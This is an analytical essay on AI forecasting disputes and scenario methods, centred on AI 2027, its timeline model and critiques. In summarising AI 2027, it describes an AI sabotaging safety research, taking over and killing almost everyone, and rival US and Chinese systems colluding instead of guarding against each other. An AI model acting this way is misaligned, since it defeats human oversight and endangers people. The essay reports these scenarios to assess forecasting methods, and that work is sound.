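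Hearing about rapid progress does not have much effect either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 2,440 American adults different accounts of how soon advanced AI would arrive. Those given shorter timelines became slightly more anxious about their jobs, but hardly changed their views on when job losses would come or what the government should do. The researchers called these beliefs "stubborn", but the small changes may have been reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, weak evidence should shift beliefs only slightly, and a paragraph in a survey is weak evidence about the future of work.

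### Values

If the two sides wanted different things, evidence could not settle their disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such a difference in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break 1,943 stated conclusions into their premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning conflicted.

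The disagreements about existential risk were mostly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled forever, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They also agree about what AI can do today, but differ on how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

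The result for jobs was similar overall, but some of the individual disagreements were partly about values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Evidence could help settle their disagreements about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will correct itself, but not their disagreement about whether a change that is good on average justifies government action.

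In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions mattered much more. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cites measured drops in loneliness among its users. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters.

Podcast guests may not give their real reasons, and the method can only detect reasons that somebody expressed or clearly implied. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the study is least reliable about values, the explanation it seems to rule out. Still, as Koçak and colleagues point out, the adversarial collaboration led to a similar conclusion by a completely different method.

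Values matter more once people have to act. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecasts but make different decisions because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

### What would change people's minds

Sarma and colleagues organise the remaining disagreement around three cruxes they call capability, diffusion and takeoff. Each can be posed as a question, with examples of observations that should shift people's views in one direction or the other.

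| Crux | Evidence for radical effects | Evidence for modest effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** can today's methods lead to AGI? | AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own | Progress stalls while spending on computing keeps rising |
| **Takeoff:** will progress speed up sharply once AI does AI research? | A laboratory's progress accelerates without a matching rise in staff or chips | AI does most of the research and progress stays steady |
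| **Diffusion:** how soon will the economy change? | Growth stays well above 5% for several years | AI can do nearly all office work, and years later growth is still 2–3% |

The software test comes from Sarma and colleagues, who want planners to choose such triggers in advance. They argue that if AI could complete projects of several weeks without help, anyone who had assumed AGI was far away would need to revise that assumption. At the rate implied by Jack Clark's figures, the length of programming task that AI can complete half the time would rise from 12 hours in May 2026 to 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the middle of 2027. Planners would presumably want a higher success rate, which would take longer.

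That result should change the views of someone who doubts that today's methods can go much further, but it should have little effect on Moll and Imas, who already expect capability to rise very fast. Growth well above 5% within their 10 to 15 years would be more telling evidence for them. The takeoff crux matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor because of their concession about self-improving AI.

An observation helps settle an argument only if the two sides expected different things. Suppose American growth next year is 2.5%. A believer in modest effects might have given such an ordinary year a 98% chance, and a believer in explosive growth by 2100 might have given it 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97, so neither has learned much. A year of 10% growth outside a recovery from a slump would be much stronger evidence, because the believer in modest effects would have thought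 it almost impossible.

Long-range radical forecasts are slow to disprove. Suppose an AI expert in 2026 gives a 25% chance to a year of 15% growth by 2100, spread evenly over the 75 years. If 25 years pass without such a year, and nothing else changes, the probability should fall only to about 18%. But if the expert had put 20 of those 25 percentage points before 2040, the probability should fall to about 6% if 2040 arrives without one. Asking forecasters how their probability is spread over time, as well as for the total, would show much sooner which of them need to change their minds.

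## How extreme scenarios are written

A scenario of an AI catastrophe has to describe, in order, the events that lead to it, while a probability estimate can leave them out. Planners developed scenario writing for situations without precedent. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, thought governments had to think about nuclear war to prepare for it. In the 1950s he wrote scenarios that covered how such a war might begin, how many people would die and how the survivors might recover.

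Pierre Wack made scenarios useful to business at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s his team described a future in which oil producers held back supply and prices jumped, so Shell's managers had already considered such a shock when it came in 1973. Wack gave managers several scenarios because they might have treated a single one as a prediction and planned for nothing else. Scenario planners have mostly continued to present more than one.

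### How AI 2027 came about

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, in April 2025. Unlike most scenarios, it mostly follows a single course of events, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy".

*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI gets better at programming during 2025 and 2026 and speeds up the company's research. In early 2027 China steals a copy of OpenBrain's model, which greatly narrows the company's lead. OpenBrain then fully automates programming, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and AI with goals of its own gradually takes over the economy and kills almost everyone in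 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months and switch to a safer design, which works.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then the first version was thrown away and the process began again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The hopeful ending was added after the bad one was finished. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

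Work on the story *AI 2027* began before its forecasting models were made, according to Eli Lifland, one of its main authors, in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety. The story's dates roughly match what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected in early 2024, when the work began. By the time the forecasting models were made, moving the story by even a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The models influenced the spacing of some milestones, but Lifland said that "mainly they were just an explanation of our reasoning".

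| Part of the scenario | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Computing power up to 2026 | Calculated from trends |
| Year in which AI becomes superhuman | Kokotajlo's judgement, which a model later supported |
| Time from automated programming to superintelligence | Arithmetic on numbers that were partly guesses |
| The AI's goals | Picked from a list of hypotheses; Lifland recalls giving this one perhaps 10–20% |
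| The theft, the leaked memo and the committee's vote | Invented as plausible examples |

The AI Futures Project considers its scenario, AI 2027, much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then it mostly extends existing trends. The group thought the events of 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The title has also misled people about the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, 2027 is the best single guess, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong.

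The scenario also includes some events that weren't the most likely ones at that step. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is about two in three, but a story that followed the most likely course every month would include none. This is a good reason to include some surprises, but it doesn't make any particular surprise more likely.

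### The model behind the date

The timeline model estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which can do all the work of its best programmers much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version extends METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, using an 80% success rate. The task length starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and initially doubles every 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to a curve where the doubling time stays the same and one where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

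| Number of doublings | Length of task | Time needed at a steady pace | Time needed if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | 6 working weeks | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 16 | 8 working years | 72 months | 36.7 months |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 180 months | 44.3 months |

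On the accelerating curve, the doubling times add up to a finite total, however many there are:

$$4.5 + 4.5 \times 0.9 + 4.5 \times 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The curve therefore reaches infinity after 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) pointed out that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start or how capable it has to become. Even if AI in 2025 could manage only a nanosecond of work, the curve would still pass any threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user cut the starting point in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which removes about 36 doublings of progress, but the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

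The shape of the curve also determines how much other disagreements matter. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle ten-year tasks, while another forecaster thought tasks of about six weeks would be enough. Getting from the lower threshold to the higher one takes more than two years at a steady pace, but about eight months on the accelerating curve.

Past data can't show which shape of curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches tasks of infinite length, while the other reaches tasks of a few months. Preferring the first curve therefore requires a reason from outside the data, and titotal found the reasons in the original write-up weak.

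titotal also found outright mistakes. A graph that the team had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. In a second, more complex version of the model, the write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code ignored the result and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools were speeding up research by only 3–30%.

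The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several of these points. The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After the team fixed all the problems the two had found, along with some smaller ones, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. In the AI 2027 story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

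However, the team did not change its position on the shape of the curve. Lifland argues that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, so its limit by METR's measure will be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. He also thinks long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Someone who can carry out a hundred-year project already has most of the skills for a five-hundred-year one, but going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate things. titotal doubts that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects.

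Even if Lifland is right, neither argument provides a date. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland called this "an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting", and expects it to last until forecasters agree on a better trend to extend.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. That is a fair reply to some of the complaints about graphs, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the two curves, because both match the past data.

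So the model gives little independent support for 2027. Kokotajlo had other reasons for expecting AGI that soon, which titotal's criticism doesn't affect. His main reasons were that AI in 2024 already seemed good at most things except long tasks, and that companies had barely begun to train it on those.

### From programming to superintelligence

The team used a separate model to estimate the speed of progress after the superhuman coder. They estimated how long human researchers would take to reach the next milestone without the new AI, then divided that time by how much the AI would speed them up. Lifland recalled estimates of about three years and a fivefold speed-up for the step to AI that also surpasses people at choosing experiments, which gives about seven months.

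The division is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. The speed-up estimates drew on surveys and rough calculations. The estimates of human research time came from Kokotajlo's ideas, which Lifland extended to more milestones. The model also did not include growth in computing power, and that omission alone would make its predicted progress too slow.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that covers both stages. In the old timeline model, if AI made researchers twice as fast, software improved twice as fast from then on. This was an error, because faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner. The new model accounts for this, and for the likelihood that investment and hiring cannot keep growing at their present rate.

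Two other changes push the date earlier. Lifland now puts 90% of the weight on an accelerating curve, up from 45%. The target is also easier to reach, because an "automated coder" has to replace a company's programmers but doesn't have to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. The new model still predicts a later date than the old one, and Lifland attributes much of the difference to the corrected error.

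As in the growth models, progress then explodes only if better software adds research effort faster than discoveries get harder to find. Lifland uses the history of AI since the 2010s to estimate how quickly discoveries get harder. To estimate how much research effort better software adds, the team surveyed people about how much the best researchers at AI companies differ from typical ones, and looked at how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability in other fields.

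The new model is more carefully built, but the evidence for it may be getting scarcer. METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure what the best AI can do, and researchers struggle to measure how much AI speeds up programmers because few programmers will agree to work without it.

### Sets of scenarios and crisis exercises

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, kept closer to Wack's rule in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It began with 25 factors that could shape AI's course and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

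Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After 20 experts commented, the team turned these into five scenarios. In one, progress levels off. In the others, a few big companies dominate, countries negotiate after a serious accident, the United States and China race each other, or AI rapidly improves itself.

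Much of the procedure is judgement, although it looks mechanical. For example, the team ruled out an all-out race between the United States and China unless AI could already automate AI research. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It is open to question, because governments can race towards a technology they only expect to work.

CFG deliberately gave no probabilities, so its five scenarios are not necessarily equally likely. Readers also cannot judge the danger from the share of scenarios that go badly. The team left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. It did not think these futures were unlikely.

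The set is also less independent of *AI 2027* than it appears, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts and CFG used the *AI 2027* projections as a guide to how much computing power companies could have. Where the two projects agree, they should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

RAND's "Day After" exercises, which Roger Molander and colleagues developed in the 1990s, use a scenario to find out what people would do. Participants play senior advisers in a future crisis, such as a nuclear or cyber attack, and then deal with its aftermath. Finally, they return to the present and discuss what the government should do to prevent the crisis or prepare for it.

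An exercise like this can reveal that two departments each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the authority to shut a system down. A writer working alone might never notice such problems, because they decide what every character does. The exercise provides evidence about how people make decisions in a crisis, though they may act differently when the stakes are real. It provides almost no evidence about how likely the crisis is, because the organisers choose it.

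### Inventing catastrophes and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining stories with probabilities, because analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of. The paper is especially concerned about what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. A town makes this mistake when it builds its flood wall to the height of the worst flood on record, even though that flood was itself higher than any before it.

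Insurers already do something like what Carpenter and colleagues have in mind. Under a terrorism insurance programme, the American government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The request specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind. These details let an insurer work out which of its customers would be affected, even though no such attack has ever happened.

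"Dark speculation" would turn this into a repeated procedure for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they watch real events and update their estimates of those too.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
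6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

For a made-up example, take a region where AI manages the electricity grid. Ordinary faults happen once every two years and cost £40 million each, or £20 million a year on average. An agency writes a story in which the AI misreads faulty sensors during a heatwave and blacks out a city for three days. Underwriters think this would happen once in 50 years and cost £4 billion. The average annual loss is the frequency multiplied by the cost:

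$$\frac{1}{50} \times £4\text{ billion} = £80\text{ million}$$

The total estimate rises from £20 million to £100 million a year, so an analyst who looked only at past faults would have missed four-fifths of it.

The story can also help identify a remedy. Suppose the blackout lasts three days because no one at the grid company can run the grid by hand. If trained staff could do so, and this cut the loss to £500 million, the average annual cost of such blackouts would fall from £80 million to £10 million. The company should then be willing to pay up to £70 million a year for those staff.

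Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the stories and another to price the risks in them. Writers may get carried away, but an independent underwriter can read a terrifying story and decide that it would almost never happen. The procedure can therefore lower fears as well as raise them. It works only if the underwriters stay calm, and the paper considers what happens when they are as anxious as the writers.

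The paper measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimates and assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about costs average out to zero. Its apparent proof that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the danger depends on both choices. If the blackout would actually happen once in 5,000 years, its average cost is £0.8 million a year and the true total is £20.8 million. The analyst who ignored the blackout and estimated £20 million would be much closer than the underwriters, who estimated £100 million.

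Car insurers can correct such errors because they see thousands of accidents a year, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such check for a catastrophe that has never happened. They also note that disasters can set off other disasters, which their model leaves out, and that a hostile AI might avoid the attacks people had imagined. They suggest trying the procedure to find out whether it is useful.

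### What a detailed story can show

The AI Futures Project says that writing out a whole scenario makes its authors notice questions they would otherwise have missed. The best evidence is an ending they wanted but failed to write, a version of the slowdown in which making AI safe took much longer than two or three months. Lifland says they tried for a while but could not make it realistic, because they found no believable reasons for the companies and governments involved to wait that long.

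Someone could give a slowdown a 40% chance of preventing disaster without noticing that the estimate depends on a quick technical fix. To tell the story, the writers had to decide how long the slowdown lasted, who ordered it and what China did in the meantime, which made that dependence harder to miss. Their failure to write a plausible long pause is only weak evidence that one is impossible. They may have lacked imagination or been wrong about what governments would accept.

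Plans can also be checked against incentives. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one commenter argued that a plan is weaker if it requires a major government or company to act against its own interests. Another objected that leaders often act on ego or whim. A third pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who can overrule them. In *AI 2027*, for example, a single committee votes on whether to slow down. The scenario depends on such a committee having the power to stop the race, which a reader might doubt. A probability estimate would not reveal that assumption.

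Detail can also hide assumptions. *AI 2027* follows one leading company partly because that makes a simpler story. Lifland thinks that a closer race between several companies would change a good deal, including how far their private models were ahead of the public ones. A reader absorbed in OpenBrain's decisions may not stop to ask what its competitors would do. (Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is.)

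A story cannot show how likely it is. *AI 2027* gives its two endings similar space, although its authors thought the bad one more likely. Every added detail also makes the exact sequence of events less probable, while a probability of human extinction covers every route to it, including those nobody has written down. Probabilities can also be combined, compared and eventually scored for accuracy.

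A scenario is hard to argue with fairly when readers can't tell which events its conclusion depends on. In the bad ending, AI kills people with a biological weapon, but Lifland says that by then the outcome is "overdetermined", meaning the AI would have had many other ways to do it, so showing that the weapon would fail would not change his mind. Evidence that AI research speeds up much less than the story assumes would matter far more, because the whole timetable depends on that speedup. Authors could make criticism easier by marking the events their conclusion depends on and giving a probability for each.

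## Reasons for and against studying unlikely extremes

Someone can think an extreme scenario unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it. The usual argument is:

1. The harm or benefit would be vast.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Preparation can change the outcome.
4. Preparation has to start before the evidence is clear.
5. Extremes therefore deserve more attention than their likelihood alone suggests.

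People already take unlikely outcomes seriously when familiar dangers are severe. Emergency departments treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) turns this reasoning into a rule for new technologies: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it.

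The rule covers which dangers to examine, but not what to do about them. It also applies to benefits. If AI could prevent millions of deaths from disease, delaying it means a large expected loss of life, so the argument doesn't automatically favour caution.

### How much an action changes

The value of preparing depends on how far it moves the probability. If an action changes the chance of a disaster from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the disaster would do damage $L$, and the action costs $C$, then on average the action is worth

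$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L - C$$

Suppose that each disaster in the table would kill 10 million people.

| Action | Risk before | Risk after | Deaths avoided on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve a small risk | 2% | 1% | 100,000 |
| Trim a large risk | 20% | 19.5% | 50,000 |
| Adopt a policy that backfires | 2% | 2.5% | −50,000 |

The 20% disaster is ten times as likely as the 2% one, but in this example halving the smaller risk saves twice as many lives as slightly reducing the larger one. If both programmes cost the same and a government can afford only one, it should choose to halve the smaller risk. The original probability still limits how much a policy can help, because no policy can cut a risk of 0.01% by a whole percentage point.

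Sarma and colleagues think officials have made so little use of forecasts partly because an official who knows that some event has a 20% chance of happening still knows almost nothing about whether a particular decision would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions instead, such as how the path of AI would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy.

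Even the starting probability can be hard to define. For an asteroid, it is the chance of a collision if nobody intervenes. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that AI has no such baseline. Companies try to make their systems controllable and reliable anyway, because customers want that, so nobody can say what the risk would be "without safety work".

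### Pascal's mugging

The first premise is hard to dispute for human extinction. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive means an average of 80 million deaths. Some philosophers also count everyone who could have lived later. If a billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, ten quadrillion (a 1 followed by 16 zeros) people would live during that period.

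Multiplying by numbers that large can justify almost anything. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, shows this with a story, using a name that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the problem. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and asks for his wallet anyway. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises to repay Pascal tomorrow with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that this is true. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

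$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99 \text{ happy days}$$

Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value, so he hands over the wallet. Being more sceptical wouldn't have helped, because if he had thought the story a thousand times less likely, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as much.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is coming, and that buying the stranger a £2 pint will keep a vaccine laboratory running. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved by buying the pint is ten.

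The descendant objects that every choice has some far-fetched link to human extinction, so these links must cancel out. The stranger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with so much at stake, even the smallest difference decides the matter. The stranger's arithmetic is right, but the descendant cannot know which choice the difference favours, so he cannot use the rule to choose.

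Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning behind the conviction that AI risk should be society's top priority. Price answers that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

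That is a good answer for a government programme that might cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but a weaker one for a single donation. If a gift lowers the risk by one part in a trillion, a donor who counts ten quadrillion future lives will conclude that it saves 10,000 people. The total risk is the same in both cases, but the donor is relying on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, much as in Pascal's wager.

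### Probabilities that nobody can check

The second premise requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable record or theory for AI catastrophe. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, points out that this figure would describe today's technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

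That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A forecaster's record on other questions is not much help in judging their estimates of unlikely extremes, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show which was better.

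Their conclusion that such exaggeration is undetectable goes too far. The trillion comes from comparing total scores, and a better test looks only at the 1% forecasts. If the rival gives 500 unrelated events a 1% chance each, about five should happen. If none does, the rival is very probably exaggerating, since accurate 1% forecasts would produce that result less than once in a hundred times. So researchers can detect the habit on ordinary questions, but not on extinction, because nobody has hundreds of extinction questions to check.

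Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, which people can check, or to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replies that everyone who takes a position on AI risk is already estimating it. When Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", they are using a word that different readers will interpret differently, and a number would be clearer. (Numbers have the same problem. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, took her own estimate of 15% as a sign of optimism, which baffled experts.)

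The Metaculus employee also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 the site's forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34%. They raised this to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is one case, chosen after the outcome was known, and the forecasters could follow news of a crisis already under way. It shows that probabilities can help with an event that has no close precedent, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction decades ahead.

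Price thinks rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers' judgement was useful even though they had no large set of past launches to draw on.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

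Governments can sometimes avoid the problem by calculating a break-even point. Suppose a £100 million programme would halve the chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion. It pays for itself if the original risk is above 0.02%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both approve it, although their estimates of the risk, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight. Superforecasters who answered close to zero might still object, and someone would have to show that the programme halves the risk.

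### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor later called this kind of danger a "speculative" risk, meaning that it might be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the question. They argue that the chance of nuclear war is different because it depends on how the future unfolds, so more observation won't remove the uncertainty. They class the risk of AI systems catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals as speculative.

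In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the distinction. It points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project also points out that nobody has a precise model of AI eroding social trust, even though Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address that danger.

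Its other example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. One group extrapolated its exponential growth and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted the worst scenarios without being able to say exactly why they would not happen. The project objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were sure they were safe.

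COVID-19 is a convenient example, since many scares have come to nothing, including the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the project itself mentions. But the project's point depends only on treating "unproven" as different from "safe", not on how often scares come true. The asteroid also supports this point, because it was a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition and the sensible response was to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks, but they object to costly restrictions in the meantime.

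### Resilience or prevention

The third premise is that preparation can change the outcome, but preparation could also make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download.

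Much of their programme would help whatever AI turns out to be, including protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and building early warning systems. Other parts, such as promoting competition and downloadable models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these parts cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

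*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against nonproliferation partly on practical grounds. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Relying on a few closely guarded models also creates a single point of failure. For example, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

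They think computer security shows that resilience can work. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and became mainly tools of defence. The earlier spread of internet attacks was painful, though, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. In biology, better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would help stop attackers whether or not they had used AI.

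The AI Futures Project answers that most real proposals restrict large companies or bind countries by treaty, and often exempt downloadable models. It also doubts that wider access makes a society better at responding to shocks. A government that suddenly needs to tighten sanctions on terrorists can do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. If AI systems have goals their developers did not intend, giving more of them to the defenders doesn't help. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

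The historical evidence for resilience against people misusing tools is fairly strong. There is no record of anyone defending against AI far more capable than its users, so on that danger the two sides still disagree about whether such AI is possible. They agree on much else, including transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the resilience policies may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is not normal, it is especially important not to slow down one's own defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

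Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience has a political weakness. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, and the US government has been slow to fund or coordinate this work, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. A fair comparison would judge both nonproliferation and resilience by how governments would actually carry them out.

### Starting before the evidence is clear

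To support the fourth premise, the AI Futures Project lists problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled. Doctors overprescribed antibiotics for decades, and some bacteria now resist almost all of them. Cities built too few houses. But these problems were already growing at the time, and it is harder to prepare for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial society, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

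Acting early can also do damage. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. It later dropped those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Sarma and colleagues note that governments need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. They could wait for signs of large job losses before paying out the money, but by then it would be too late to start building the system. The case for starting early is strongest for measures like this, which take a long time to build and cost little if they go unused.

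Sarma and colleagues propose a middle course, in which governments prepare for AI scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are. Military planners already work this way when they plan for a war over Taiwan. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to include scenarios in which AGI arrives soon, and to favour measures that are useful in many futures. They also warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions, and that the innovations a bad rule prevents are impossible to count.

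This avoids arguing over whether a risk is 1% or 5%, but someone still has to decide what counts as plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. An official who leaves out aliens and includes superintelligence has made a rough judgement of probability without writing it down, which makes it harder for others to challenge.

In practice, officials would probably draw up the list with advice from experts, some of whom work for AI companies and gain from being taken seriously. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their own study, with people directing and checking the work.)

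The choice of scenario matters less when the stakes are low. Officials who include a far-fetched scenario in a planning exercise waste a few days, but if they use it to ban a product, the people harmed by the ban can reasonably ask who found the scenario plausible, and on what evidence.

### Do extremes crowd out present harms?

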